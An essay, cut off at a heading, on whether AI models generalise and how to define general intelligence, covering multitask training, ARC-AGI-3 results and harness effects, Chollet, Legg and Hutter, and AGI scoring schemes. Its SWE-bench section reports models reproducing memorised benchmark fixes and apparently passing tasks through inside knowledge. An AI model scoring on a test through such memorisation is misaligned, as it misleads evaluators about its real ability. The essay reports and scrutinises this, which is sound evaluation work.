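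*Multitask Prompted Training Enables Zero-Shot Task Generalization* (2021) reported similar results for a model called T0. Fine-tuning on many tasks improved the model's performance on four types of task that were left out of the fine-tuning, and T0 matched or beat GPT-3 on 9 of 11 data sets. Fine-tuning on more data sets usually improved performance further. Comparing T0 with the same model without this fine-tuning is more informative than comparing it with GPT-3, because GPT-3 was trained differently from the start.

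Both models were pre-trained on huge amounts of text, and people all over the internet argue about whether one claim follows from another. A type of task that was absent from fine-tuning therefore probably appeared in pre-training. As with reinforcement learning, fine-tuning may only have made the models better at using skills they already had.

### Reinforcement learning in many environments

More recent attempts use environments, in which a model can act and a verifier can score the result. An environment might be a game, a spreadsheet program or a generator of logic puzzles. *RLVE* (2025) describes 400 environments that generate problems and keep adjusting the difficulty so that the model can learn from them.

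The researchers started with a small model that was already good at reasoning for its size. Training it in all 400 environments raised its average score on six reasoning benchmarks by 3.37 percentage points. Continuing its original training raised the average by only 0.49 points, even with more than three times as much computing. Adding environments consistently helped. This is evidence that practice on a wide range of problems carries over to other reasoning tests. But the gain was modest, and better reasoning scores are weak evidence that the model also improved at other kinds of tasks, such as drafting contracts.

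Training on many tasks at once can also work badly. In *SEAgent* (2025), a single model trained to operate several computer programs did worse than specialist models trained on one program each. The researchers then trained the specialists first, had a single model copy their successful attempts, and gave that model further practice on all the programs. This model did better than the specialists' combined results.

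That is encouraging for the idea of training one system on the best performance at each task. The system ended up better than the specialists, so it did more than store their skills. But it had practised on the same programs, so the comparison doesn't show how it would handle an unfamiliar one. *RLVE* and *SEAgent* also used models far weaker than those of 2026, but *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) still lists unseen environments and tasks among the main challenges for systems meant to do many things.

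### Sutskever's two students

Ilya Sutskever, who co-founded OpenAI and now runs Safe Superintelligence, thinks training with present methods carries over badly to new tasks. In the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel's November 2025 interview *Ilya Sutskever*, he said that models "generalize dramatically worse than people". He was trying to explain why they did so well on difficult tests but had much less economic effect than their scores suggested. He gave the example of a model that fixes a bug in a program but introduces another. When the user points out the new bug, the model fixes it and brings back the first one.

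One of his explanations is that companies choose their training with the tests in mind. Their teams create new training environments, and people who want good results at a product launch tend to look to the tests for ideas. This would do little harm if skills carried over well to new tasks, but if they don't, a company can end up with a model that gets excellent test scores and disappoints on ordinary work.

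Sutskever compared two students of competitive programming. One practises for 10,000 hours, solves every problem available and becomes one of the best. The other practises for only 100 hours and also does very well. Most people would expect the second to have the better career, and Sutskever thinks models are like the first, only more so. When Patel asked what the second student had been doing before those 100 hours, Sutskever said that some people just have "it". He did not explain what "it" is, which is what developers would need to reproduce.

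He takes the fact that people learn mathematics and programming quickly and reliably as a sign that they have a better way of learning, not just more built-in knowledge. Evolution may have prepared people to see and move, he says, which would help explain how a teenager can learn to drive in about ten hours, but mathematics and programming are too recent for evolution to have prepared people for them.

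Patel pointed out that developers could respond by adding more environments or by finding a way for models to learn more from each one. Training on the best-known answers to a huge range of tasks is the first approach. In *Thoughts on AI progress (Dec 2025)*, Patel (2025) treated the money going into it as a bad sign. Companies were paying for environments that teach models to use a web browser or build financial models in Excel. He argued that there would be no point in training a model on such skills beforehand if these companies were close to building something that learned like a person.

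Sutskever argues that models need much more practice than people and that what they learn carries over badly. The first claim can be true without the second. The model in the regression experiment needed more than 16,000 tasks, but it then learned new ones from a handful of examples about as well as any method could. Heavy training is therefore weak evidence of poor carry-over. Slow economic effects are weak evidence too, because companies can take years to reorganise their work around any new tool. Sutskever offered an expert's opinion supported by a few examples, and testing it requires tasks that models haven't practised.

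### When models have already seen the test

It is difficult to find tasks that a model hasn't seen in training. SWE-bench Verified, for years one of the best-known tests of programming ability, contains 500 real problems from public software projects. A model gets a description of each problem and the code from before the fix, and its changes have to pass tests that it can't see. But the fixes are public, and developers train models on public code, so a model may have trained on the fixes. Such overlap between a benchmark and the training data is called contamination.

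OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes a test of whether models had memorized the benchmark's problems. For each problem, GPT-5 spent up to 15 turns trying to get another model to reveal what it remembered. The models tested were GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash, from three different companies. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the description for some problems. Gemini 3 Flash did this for one problem when given only its identification number.

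In the audit, OpenAI also had at least six engineers review each of 138 problems that its o3 model had not solved consistently in 64 attempts. They found serious flaws in 59.4 per cent of the problems. Some tests, for example, required a function name that the description never mentioned, so they rejected correct solutions.

That is about 82 problems, or 16 per cent of the benchmark. If nobody could pass those without inside knowledge, an honest programmer could score at most about 84 per cent. The leading models had reached 80.9 per cent. OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 problems that the company considered almost impossible. In one case, the model's reasoning included a setting that the tests required but the problem description didn't ask for, along with the correct version of the software that had introduced it.

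The audit shows that a high score on SWE-bench Verified was no longer good evidence of skill. It doesn't show how much of the score came from memory, or that the models would do badly on code they had never seen. Faulty tests lower scores and contamination raises them, so the models' true skill could be higher or lower than the published figure suggests.

OpenAI recommended that other developers use a harder benchmark, SWE-Bench Pro, where it had found less contamination. In eight months, leading models' scores on its public problems rose from 23.3 to 80.3 per cent. OpenAI then audited that benchmark too. *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* reports that about 30 per cent of its tasks were broken, including some with tests so weak that an incomplete fix could pass. OpenAI withdrew its recommendation.

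### Games without instructions

To avoid this problem, the ARC Prize Foundation has made public only 25 of the 135 small puzzle games in its ARC-AGI-3 benchmark. François Chollet, who co-founded the foundation, defines intelligence by how efficiently a system acquires new skills. Each game appears on a grid of 64 by 64 coloured squares, and the player can press a few keys or click on a square. The player isn't told the rules or the aim and has to work out both by trying things.

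*ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the paper that introduced the benchmark, describes games meant to require no knowledge beyond basic ideas such as objects, symmetry and gravity. They contain no words, numbers or familiar symbols. Each game also has to differ from the others. The designers treated two games as probably too similar if one program could solve both and be at most half as long as two separate solutions joined together. Ten members of the public tried each game, and the designers considered only games that at least two of them completed.

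Players score more for using fewer moves. If a typical successful person finishes a level in h moves and the model takes a, the model gets

(h / a)²

with a cap for unusually short solutions. Taking twice as many moves as the person earns 25 per cent, and taking ten times as many earns 1 per cent. Later levels count for more, because a player has to combine what the earlier ones taught.

| 2026 | Model | Set-up | Score on hidden games |
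|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | standard | 0.5% |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | standard | 7.8% |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | standard | 30.2% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | standard | 62.7% |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | OpenAI's memory features | 99.9% |

In March, models that could write complex software failed almost completely at the puzzles in these games, which untrained people solved on first sight. This looked like strong support for Sutskever, but within six months models were no longer failing so badly.

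### Why one model has two scores

Astra's two scores come from different harnesses. A harness is the software around a model that passes it information, carries out its actions and controls what it remembers. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) explains that the standard harness deleted GPT-5.6 Sol's private reasoning after every move and kept only a record of its moves and short notes. Once the record passed 175,000 characters, the harness also dropped the oldest part. Sol had to work out the game again at each turn from what remained of the record.

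OpenAI changed two settings, one to keep Sol's reasoning between moves and the other to summarise old material instead of deleting it. Sol then scored 38.3 per cent on the public games, up from 13.3 per cent, and wrote a sixth as much text. OpenAI estimated that the average human tester would score 48 per cent on the same games.

ARC Prize then tested Astra both with OpenAI's features and in the standard harness, and memory made a large difference. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports that Astra scored 96.7 per cent with the features, even with its reasoning effort set to "none", compared with 62.7 per cent in the standard harness at maximum effort.

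*Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) points out that changing what a model can observe or do creates a different test, even if the puzzles stay the same. Comparisons between models therefore have to keep those conditions fixed. Many reports compare Astra's 99.9 per cent with Sol's 7.8, but Sol's score came from the standard harness and Astra's did not. TNW, which had made the same mistake in its launch coverage, gives Astra's comparable score as 62.7 per cent in *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*.

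The higher score is still relevant to whether learning carries over, because OpenAI's memory features contain nothing about the games, any developer can use them, and people who play the games also remember what they were thinking. By contrast, researchers supplied much of the skill in a March test of Claude Opus 4.6 by designing a harness around a few public games. The model scored 97.1 per cent on a variant of one game with the harness and 0 without it. On another game, it scored 0 either way.

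### What the games can establish

Unless the hidden games leaked, Astra got its score by working out unfamiliar rules from experience, not by recalling answers or using a ready-made skill for each game. With OpenAI's memory features and maximum reasoning effort, it needed fewer moves than the typical successful person on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average. ARC Prize had expected people to keep their lead on this measure even after models could finish the games. For this family of tasks, the claim that models learn much worse than people is out of date.

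The comparison counts only moves within a game, so it leaves out the enormous amount of earlier training and the cost. The 99.9 per cent run cost roughly 340 dollars a game, while ARC Prize paid its human testers about 13 dollars a game before bonuses.

It is also unclear how new the games were to the model. Once the benchmark was public, a company could have generated thousands of similar games and trained on them. *ARC-AGI-3* argues that something like this happened with the two earlier ARC benchmarks, perhaps by accident. Those benchmarks used grids of numbers that stood for colours. When ARC Prize tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think without telling it which number meant which colour, it used the correct colours in its reasoning anyway.

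ARC Prize tried to make this harder by giving the hidden games different mechanics from the public ones. ARC Prize (2026) reported that one competition entrant found results on the public games to be a poor predictor of leaderboard results. Practice on similar games could still have helped a great deal. In Kirsch and colleagues' experiment, training on thousands of variants of one task produced a real ability to learn new ones. Astra's ability could therefore be real even if it came from training on similar games, but it might extend only to short puzzle games with fixed rules.

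Astra's results in other fields give some reason to doubt that the eightfold rise in its score on unfamiliar games came from a general improvement in learning. According to TNW, Artificial Analysis gave Astra 61 on its general index at launch, the same as Sol, the model it replaced. Astra made fewer false claims and did better at long office tasks, but worse at banking support, scientific programming and reasoning over long documents. An index can hide real gains by averaging them with losses, but if Astra had become much better at learning in general, we would expect more of its other scores to have risen.

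## Whether high scores across many tasks count as general intelligence

If GPT-6 Astra's scores had risen in every field, and not just on unfamiliar games, people would still disagree about whether it had general intelligence. The argument that high scores are enough has three premises:

1. General intelligence is the ability to do well across a wide range of tasks.
2. The system does well across a wide range of tasks.
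3. How it does so is irrelevant.

The first premise defines intelligence by performance. Critics who reject it usually prefer to define intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills. If the first premise is a complete definition, the third adds nothing. The third still deserves separate attention because many people think performance is good evidence of intelligence but deny that intelligence is only performance.

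### Who makes the argument

One LessWrong answer proposed a test for general intelligence. For example, developers might train a model to rebuild Chevrolet engines in a simulated garage, then test it on Ford engines, which it has never practised on. The test would contain more than 10,000 such tasks from many fields. Regardless of how it worked internally, a model would count as AGI if it reached human level on as many tasks as the average person does, and as superintelligent if its expected score on every task were higher than any living person's. At an hour per task, the test would take a full-time worker about five years, so the human scores would have to come from samples.

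A system that had only stored best-known answers would fail this test, because it would have stored none for the 10,000 tasks. But new tasks can closely resemble familiar ones, as a Ford engine resembles a Chevrolet engine, so a model could pass many such tests and still be unable to do a kind of work that nobody had thought to include.

Google DeepMind's framework, Levels of AGI, is more detailed. Morris, Sohl-Dickstein and colleagues (2023), in *Position*, reviewed nine earlier definitions and concluded that AGI should depend on capabilities, not on the processes behind them. They gave practical reasons. Scientists don't agree on how to detect consciousness in a machine, for example, and language models do well without learning as people do. The framework rates a system by its performance on most non-physical tasks:

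| Level | Minimum performance | Narrow example | General example in 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emerging | equal to an unskilled person | simple rule-based programs | ChatGPT |
| Competent | median skilled adult | Siri | none |
| Expert | 90th percentile of skilled adults | Grammarly | none |
| Exceptional | 99th percentile of skilled adults | Deep Blue | none |
| Superhuman | better than everyone | AlphaFold | none |

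The percentiles compare a system only with people who have the relevant skill, so the levels are much harder to reach than a high total score. A system that outscored the lawyer, the doctor and the engineer overall but scored lower than each of them in their own field would not be Competent.

Morris and colleagues also treat some abilities as prerequisites for generality, including learning new tasks and knowing when to ask a person for help. A system that knew every answer but couldn't learn wouldn't qualify as general, even though their framework doesn't depend on how a system works.

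*Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026) credits the framework with treating generality explicitly, but finds that it needs more detail on how percentiles correspond to levels and lacks a procedure for changing the levels or the tests. *From AGI to ASI* (2026) defines AGI as the framework's Competent level and reserves "superintelligence" for systems that outperform large groups of human experts at virtually everything. Matching the best-known answers would not be enough for superintelligence in this sense, because large groups of experts produced many of those answers.

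Others think AI has already reached general intelligence. In *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?*, published in *Nature*, Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) conclude that "by reasonable standards" some artificial systems are generally intelligent (quoted in Daily Nous' *Is Artificial General Intelligence Here?*). They look for breadth, meaning ability in several domains such as mathematics, language and practical reasoning, and depth, meaning strong performance within each.

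They argue largely by rejecting requirements that people don't meet either. According to an article by Erika Johnson for the University of California, they argue that general intelligence doesn't require perfection, mastery of every subject, a human-like design or a body. They point out that the physicist Stephen Hawking communicated almost entirely through text and synthesised speech. They also reject speed and efficiency as defining qualities. They conclude that if individual people have general intelligence, so do current language models.

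Chen and colleagues sort the evidence for general intelligence into three tiers. The lowest is adequate conversation, which the Turing test measures by whether a machine can pass as human in typed exchanges. The next includes gold-medal performance at olympiads, doctoral-level problem solving in several fields and competent creative work. The highest is revolutionary scientific discovery, which very few people achieve. They think the leading models have reached the first two tiers.

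The evidence for the lowest tier is striking but weak. In a 2025 experiment in San Diego, judges took the language model GPT-4.5 for a human 73 per cent of the time, more often than they did the actual humans. Morris and colleagues had already objected that the Turing test often shows how easy people are to fool. The evidence for the second tier is better, though a model can win olympiad medals and still miscount the steaming mugs in a picture.

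*Turing cycles* (2026), an online reply, objects that the essay slips from "general intelligence" to "AGI". The difference matters because people often use "AGI" for something much more demanding. OpenAI's charter, for example, defines it as highly autonomous systems that outperform people at most economically valuable work. A model could have some general intelligence, as a child does, and still fall far short of that definition. The reply's larger complaint is that the question is a bad one.

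The claim that AGI has arrived dates back to at least 2023, when Noema's *Artificial General Intelligence Is Already Here* said that models had achieved generality and compared them to ENIAC, the 1945 machine now recognised as the first general-purpose electronic computer. Morris and colleagues replied that generality isn't enough without sufficient performance. For example, a model might attempt both mathematics and programming but often be wrong.

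### A formula that rewards learning

The most exact performance definition dates from well before these debates. Legg and Hutter (2007), in *Universal Intelligence*, boiled down dozens of informal definitions to an agent's ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. An agent can be a person, an animal or a program. An environment is anything that responds to the agent's actions with observations and rewards, as a game does. They defined the universal intelligence of an agent π as

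Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) · V(π, μ)

The sum runs over every environment μ that a computer could simulate and whose total reward never exceeds 1. V(π, μ) is the total reward the agent can expect to earn in that environment. K(μ) is the length in bits of the shortest program that describes the environment, so each extra bit halves the environment's weight. An environment that takes 10 bits to describe counts 1,024 times as much as one that takes 20.

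There are infinitely many environments, so they can't all have equal weight. Legg and Hutter give simpler ones more weight because an intelligent agent should prefer the simplest explanation that fits what it has seen. For example, most people continue the sequence 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10, although a more complicated formula fits the same four numbers and gives 58.

The formula adds up performance across environments, but an agent has no information at the start about which environment it is in. Suppose a game has two levers and lasts ten rounds. In one version, the left lever gives a reward of 0.1 every time and the right lever gives nothing. In the other, the rewards are swapped. The versions are about equally complex, so the formula gives them equal weight.

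| Agent | Left lever pays | Right lever pays | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always pulls left | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switches after three pulls without reward | 1 | 0.7 | 0.85 |
| Switches after one pull without reward | 1 | 0.9 | 0.95 |

A store with one fixed answer to this game can't average more than 0.5, whichever lever it names. An agent that learns does better, and faster learning raises its average further. Legg and Hutter's shorter paper, *A Formal Measure of Machine Intelligence*, explains that intelligence is the ability to deal with possibilities that nobody could wholly anticipate, rather than with one fixed and known environment.

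The chess computer Deep Blue, which beat the world champion Garry Kasparov in 1997, scores very low. Chess takes many bits to describe, so playing it superbly adds almost nothing to the sum, and Deep Blue can do nothing else. Legg and Hutter rank it below a very simple program that records which actions have brought rewards and usually repeats the best one. That program would be very bad at chess but would learn easy patterns in almost any environment. A system that stored the best-known answers to a million hard tasks would also score low, because each task would add very little and the stored answers would not raise its score in the simple environments that count most.

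Nobody can calculate anyone's score, because no program can work out K in general. *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011) calls this the major downside of the definition and proposes an approximation. The ranking of two agents can also depend on which computer language we use to measure the length of programs. Legg and Hutter derived the measure largely from experts' definitions of human intelligence, yet they suspected that people might not score especially well compared with some learning algorithms, because much of the human brain specialises in handling sights, sounds and other sensations.

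### Whether the tasks cover a wide enough range

Any practical test uses a sample of tasks, so the truth of the second premise depends on how well the sample represents the rest. Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, would stop talking about intelligence and measure generality instead. Let f(t) be a model's score on task t, between 0 and 1, and let Q be the probability that each task comes up. The model's generality is then its expected score:

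generality = E[f(t)], with t drawn from Q

A system's benchmark score can be much higher than its generality. Suppose a system scores 1 on every task in a benchmark, those tasks make up 10 per cent of what people want done, and it scores 0.2 on everything else. Its benchmark score is 1, but its generality is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.28.

Dhar and colleagues illustrate the difference with engineers who build sports robots. One trains a robot on handball, badminton and polo, while another trains a robot only on handball and badminton and finds that it fails at polo. The first robot has practised all three sports, so its success shows only that it helps to train on the tasks that will come up, not how the robot would cope with a sport it hasn't practised, such as tennis.

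The proposal to train on best-known answers is limited in range because it includes only tasks that a computer can grade. Morris and colleagues warn that tests which are easy to automate may miss skills that people value, including social and artistic ones. The commenter who made the proposal accepted this limit, arguing that a machine that could handle construction, logistics and programming could copy and improve itself, so it would hardly matter how well it wrote novels. That may be a good reason to worry about such a machine, but it doesn't make the machine's abilities any broader.

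Researchers do not yet have tests that match the definitions. *Measuring Progress Toward AGI* (2026), a follow-up to the Levels framework, finds that existing tests don't cover the full range of human cognition and lack solid comparisons with human performance. It proposes a list of abilities an AGI should match, so that researchers can at least see which ones nobody has tested.

### A machine that looks up every reply

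In 1981 the philosopher Ned Block attacked the third premise with a thought experiment, which Legg and Hutter discuss. Block described a machine that holds a typed conversation. Its designers have stored a list with one sensible reply for every way the conversation could have gone so far. The machine finds the current conversation in the list and prints the stored reply.

A machine whose replies were all written by people could pass the Turing test, yet it seems to have no intelligence of its own, because any intelligence in the replies belongs to the people who wrote them. If that is right, two systems can behave identically even though only one is intelligent, so good performance is not enough for intelligence.

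Block's machine is more powerful than a table with one answer per task, because its entries cover whole sequences of events. For the game with two levers, one entry could list "pull right" as the move to make after the left lever gives no reward. The machine would then seem to learn, although its designers had worked out every step in advance. A large enough table of this kind could score as high on Legg and Hutter's measure as a real learner.

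Legg and Hutter count a machine as intelligent if it succeeds in a huge range of environments, whether it uses a clever algorithm or an absurdly large table. The philosopher John Searle imagined a system that answers questions in Chinese without understanding any of them. Legg and Hutter reply that understanding matters to them only if it affects what the system can do. Someone who thinks intelligence requires understanding or consciousness will find this reply unsatisfying, but no test of performance could settle that disagreement.

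Nobody could build Block's machine. Legg and Hutter mention that people can predict English text well enough to compress it to about one bit per character. At that rate, a judge who types 300 characters, or about fifty words, could produce roughly 2³⁰⁰ different sensible texts, which is about 10⁹⁰. Common estimates put the number of atoms in the observable universe at around 10⁸⁰.

This suggests a reply to Block. A machine small enough to build that converses well about everything must store something much shorter than a list of conversations, such as facts, rules and methods that each apply to many conversations. Compressing the list in this way requires the machine to generalise. The computer scientist David Dowe proposed adding an explicit requirement to the Turing test that the machine have a compressed representation of its subject.

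A system could score highly by looking up stored answers in a table. Such a table would be too large to build for open-ended conversation, but not for a fixed collection of tasks. A million best-known answers of 3,000 characters each would take up about three gigabytes, which would fit on a phone. High scores rule out a table only if there are far more possible questions than a table could hold and the testers choose among them unpredictably.

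Compression doesn't guarantee the right kind of generalisation either. In the regression experiment by Raventós and colleagues, models trained on few tasks compressed their data into what amounted to a short list of rules, and still did badly on new tasks. So the size of Block's machine is a good reason to think that a successful language model generalises to some extent, but we can't infer from it how far.

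### Whether training can buy intelligence

François Chollet objects to the first premise, and his objection applies to machines that people can build. In *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019), he argued that developers can "buy" almost any level of skill with enough training data or built-in knowledge. Skill gained this way doesn't show how well the system would handle anything else. Training on a vast collection of best-known answers is a clear example of what he had in mind.

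Chollet thinks skill misleads us about machines because it is good evidence of intelligence in people. Nobody is born knowing chess, so someone who plays it well must have learned it with a general ability that could have been used to learn many other things. A chess program may have no such ability, since its programmers did the learning for it. Chollet explains the "AI effect", the tendency to stop saying a task requires intelligence once a computer can do it, in the same way. He thinks the critics who do this have correctly noticed that the intelligence was in the researchers who built the program, though others accuse these critics of changing their standards.

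Both ideas of intelligence go back to the beginnings of AI research. Marvin Minsky described the field's aim as making machines do things that would require intelligence if people did them. John McCarthy's view has been paraphrased as emphasising tasks that machines have never seen or been prepared for. Psychologists similarly distinguish crystallised intelligence, which consists of acquired knowledge and skills, from fluid intelligence, the ability to deal with new problems.

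Chollet defines intelligence as how efficiently a system acquires skills, given what was built into it, how much practice it had and how far the tasks differ from what it was prepared for. If one program learns to win 90 per cent of its matches at a new card game after 50 practice matches, and another reaches the same level after 5 million, the first is more intelligent under this definition, unless its designers had built in a winning strategy.

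One reply is that people draw on long training too. An adult who learns a card game in ten minutes has probably played other games, understands the rules because of years spent learning a language, and has a brain shaped by evolution. By this reasoning, a language model's training on text should not disqualify it from having general intelligence any more than a lawyer's education disqualifies the lawyer.

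Chollet's definition allows for this, because it counts built-in knowledge and experience for people as well as for machines. But both are hard to measure. Nobody knows how many pages of text are equivalent to a childhood, or to a million years of evolution. Chollet's ARC puzzles limit the knowledge a player needs but not the practice a model has had, so even GPT-6 Astra's near-perfect score on ARC-AGI-3 does not settle this question.

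Other critics doubt that efficiency is what we mean by intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024), a dialogue, accepts that learning efficiently is a sign of intelligence but doubts that the everyday idea includes nothing else. Someone with severe amnesia may be unable to acquire any lasting skill and yet reason well about an unfamiliar legal case, and most people would call that person intelligent. Legg and Hutter make a related point about computing power. If a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the human just because its brain was smaller. But they do give credit for learning from less data, as the game with two levers shows.

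Which definition is more useful depends on the purpose. Chollet himself says measuring skill is appropriate when the task is all we want the system to do. A hospital that needs scans read accurately has no reason to care how many scans the system trained on. But if a new disease appeared, the hospital would want to know how many examples the system would need to learn to recognise it.

### Whether people are general

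Most of these definitions use people as the model of general intelligence. In *AI Must Embrace Specialization via Superhuman Adaptable Intelligence*, Goldfeder, Wyder and colleagues (2026) deny that people are general at all. In their view, evolution made us good at what our survival required, and we don't notice other tasks because we can't do them. They say that Magnus Carlsen, perhaps the greatest chess player ever, is good at chess only by human standards, since a program that beats him is not especially hard to write.

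Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, had already disputed this with Yann LeCun, one of the group. He said LeCun was confusing general intelligence with universal intelligence, meaning success in every possible environment. In his view, a brain is general because with enough time, memory and data it could learn anything that a computer can compute. Goldfeder and colleagues reply that people never have unlimited time and memory, and that under real conditions they can handle only a tiny fraction of all possible problems.

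Goldfeder and colleagues are right that people can do only a fraction of all possible tasks, but generality can be a matter of degree. People can learn chess, plumbing and Latin, while Deep Blue could only play chess. A word for that difference is useful even if neither can navigate by sonar like a bat. Chollet calls human intelligence general only "in a limited sense", which Goldfeder and colleagues consider a contradiction.

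The disagreement has a limited effect on the *Nature* essay, in which Chen and colleagues argue that models have general intelligence if people do. If people don't, the essay gives no reason to say that models do, but its comparison of models with people could still be correct.

Goldfeder and colleagues propose superhuman adaptable intelligence as an alternative goal. A system with it could learn to outperform people at any task they can do, and learn useful tasks that people can't do. They measure it by how quickly a system acquires new skills. They prefer this to definitions based on performance partly because a list of everything a system should be able to do would never be complete.

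Goldfeder and colleagues propose measuring how fast a system learns, but that result also depends on which tasks testers choose. A system may learn programming languages quickly but be slow to learn to diagnose illnesses. The proposal covers only useful tasks, and they leave open how to decide which tasks are useful.

They would also advise against training one system on everything. They argue that an AI that has to fold both proteins and laundry will probably do each worse than a specialist with the same resources. One of their reasons is the "no free lunch" theorem, which shows that no single method works best on every possible problem. Legg and Hutter had answered this argument in 2007 by noting that the standard theorem treats all problems as equally likely, while their measure gives simple environments more weight. Real tasks also share structure, so practice at one can help with another.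 In *SEAgent*, a single model outperformed the specialists, but only after copying them.

### Three systems compared

The table shows how three hypothetical systems would do under the main definitions of general intelligence. The first gives the best-known answer to every problem that has one, but can't learn. The second is about as good as the average skilled person at everything, and learns new tasks quickly. The third gives the same answers as the first and learns as quickly as the second.

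| Definition | Knows every answer, can't learn | Average, learns quickly | Knows every answer, learns quickly |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 unseen tasks | not AGI | AGI | AGI, perhaps superintelligent |
| Levels of AGI | not a general system | Competent | Exceptional or Superhuman |
| Chen and colleagues | unclear | generally intelligent | generally intelligent |
| Legg and Hutter | low | much higher | highest |
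| Chollet | close to zero | high | equally high |
| Goldfeder and colleagues | fails | passes if it can learn to beat people at any task | passes on the same condition |

The *Nature* essay doesn't clearly settle whether the system that can't learn counts as generally intelligent. The system has breadth and depth on known problems, and Chen and colleagues don't require fast learning. But they are looking for the flexible competence of human thought, and a system that fails whenever a problem has no known answer has little of that.

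Under Chollet's definition, the system that knows every answer and learns quickly is no more intelligent than the average one, because they learn equally well. Yet most people would rather have the more knowledgeable system as their doctor. Performance definitions capture that difference in usefulness, which Chollet deliberately left out of his definition.

The system that can't learn does badly under almost every definition of general intelligence, even those whose supporters say that only performance matters. These supporters either include unseen tasks in their tests or list learning among the abilities a general system must have. They therefore give little support to the simplest version of the argument, that full marks on a fixed collection of tasks are enough.

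Real language models don't fit neatly into any of the columns. Developers normally stop changing a model's weights before releasing it, so in one sense it can't learn. But it can still pick up a new rule from examples in its input, as the models in the regression experiment did. It loses that rule when the conversation ends, unless other software saves it. So someone who counts only lasting skills as learning will put the model much closer to the first column than someone who also counts what it learns during a task.

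## What averages and correlations between benchmarks show

A model may solve very hard problems yet be unable to remember anything after a conversation ends, so its abilities are hard to sum up in one verdict. Some researchers score each ability separately and average the results. Others collect many models' scores on many benchmarks and look for scores that rise and fall together.

### Ten abilities worth ten points each

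*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as an AI that matches or exceeds the versatility and proficiency of a well-educated adult. A system can earn up to 100 points for abilities drawn from Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory, the model of human intelligence behind most modern intelligence tests, and it counts as AGI if it earns all 100.

| Ability | One of the tasks | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
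|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | say what happens to a glass bottle dropped on concrete | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | find the typos in a passage | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | solve a problem in calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | plan a trip that meets several conditions | 0 | 7 |
| Working memory | put a few nonsense words in alphabetical order | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | recall the plot of a film shown last weekend | 0 | 0 |
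| Long-term memory retrieval | list many uses for a pencil | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | find the way through a maze | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | repeat a rhythm | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | copy out a passage quickly | 3 | 3 |
| Total | | 27 | 57 |

GPT-4 scored zero on four of the ten abilities, and GPT-5 scored zero on one, long-term memory storage. GPT-5 also scored zero on parts of other abilities. For example, four of the ten points for memory retrieval are for not making things up, and it earned none of them. It also failed to work out a hidden sorting rule when told only whether each attempt was right. GPT-6 Astra's results on unfamiliar games suggest that newer models would do better on the sorting task.

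The scheme gives no credit for knowing more than a well-educated adult. A system that has solved an open problem in mathematics gets the same ten points as one that has mastered only school and early university mathematics. A system trained on the best-known answers could get full marks for mathematics and still lose all ten points for memory storage if it couldn't learn anything after training.

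Developers often work around a model's poor memory by giving it very long inputs or a search tool. Hendrycks and colleagues think such workarounds hide the weakness, because long inputs are expensive and don't scale to tasks that take weeks. But people also rely on notes and libraries. Krakauer (2026), in *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI*, compares testing models without their tools to testing literate people without letting them write anything down.

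### Averages that punish weak spots

Hendrycks and colleagues warn that their total can mislead, since a system with 90 points and no memory storage would have a kind of amnesia. They recommend publishing all ten scores. Fourati (2025), in *A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI*, proposes a different average. For n abilities with scores sᵢ, he uses a family of means that depends on a number p:

Mₚ = ((1/n) Σᵢ sᵢᵖ)^(1/p)

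When p is 1, this is the arithmetic mean, in which a high score can make up for a low one. Low scores matter more as p falls. At p = 0 the formula becomes the geometric mean, the nth root of the product of the n scores, and at p = −1 it is the harmonic mean, which gives low scores even more weight.

Suppose three systems each have an arithmetic mean of 60 on four abilities:

| Scores | Arithmetic mean | Geometric mean | Harmonic mean |
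|---|---|---|---|
| 60, 60, 60, 60 | 60 | 60 | 60 |
| 90, 90, 50, 10 | 60 | 45 | 28 |
| 80, 80, 80, 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

The even system scores 60 under every mean. The system with a zero beats it on three of the four abilities but has a geometric mean of zero, because that mean multiplies the scores together.

Fourati avoids choosing one value of p by averaging Mₚ over the whole range from −1 to 1. GPT-4 scores 7 per cent on this measure and GPT-5 scores 24. A system with full marks on nine abilities and zero on the tenth would score just under 40, although its arithmetic mean would be 90.

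He argues that a serious weakness in one ability limits the others, because abilities depend on each other, as reasoning depends on working memory. This is plausible for memory but less so for some other abilities. A profoundly deaf person might score zero for auditory processing, and so have a geometric mean of zero, but nobody would conclude that the person lacked general intelligence.

The zeros also make the geometric mean depend on the tiny constant that Fourati substitutes for them. GPT-5's geometric mean should be 0, because its score for memory storage is 0, but with this constant Fourati reports 16. If the constant were a thousand times smaller, the result would be 8.

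Fourati supports these figures by comparing them with results on other benchmarks. Two versions of GPT-5 scored about 18 and 10 per cent on ARC-AGI-2, an earlier set of ARC puzzles, which is closer to the model's 24 per cent than to its arithmetic mean. GPT-4's 7 per cent is close to its 6 per cent on a difficult reasoning benchmark. This is weak evidence, because researchers design such benchmarks to be hard for current models, so almost any measure that produces low numbers will roughly agree with them.

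### How the list of abilities decides the score

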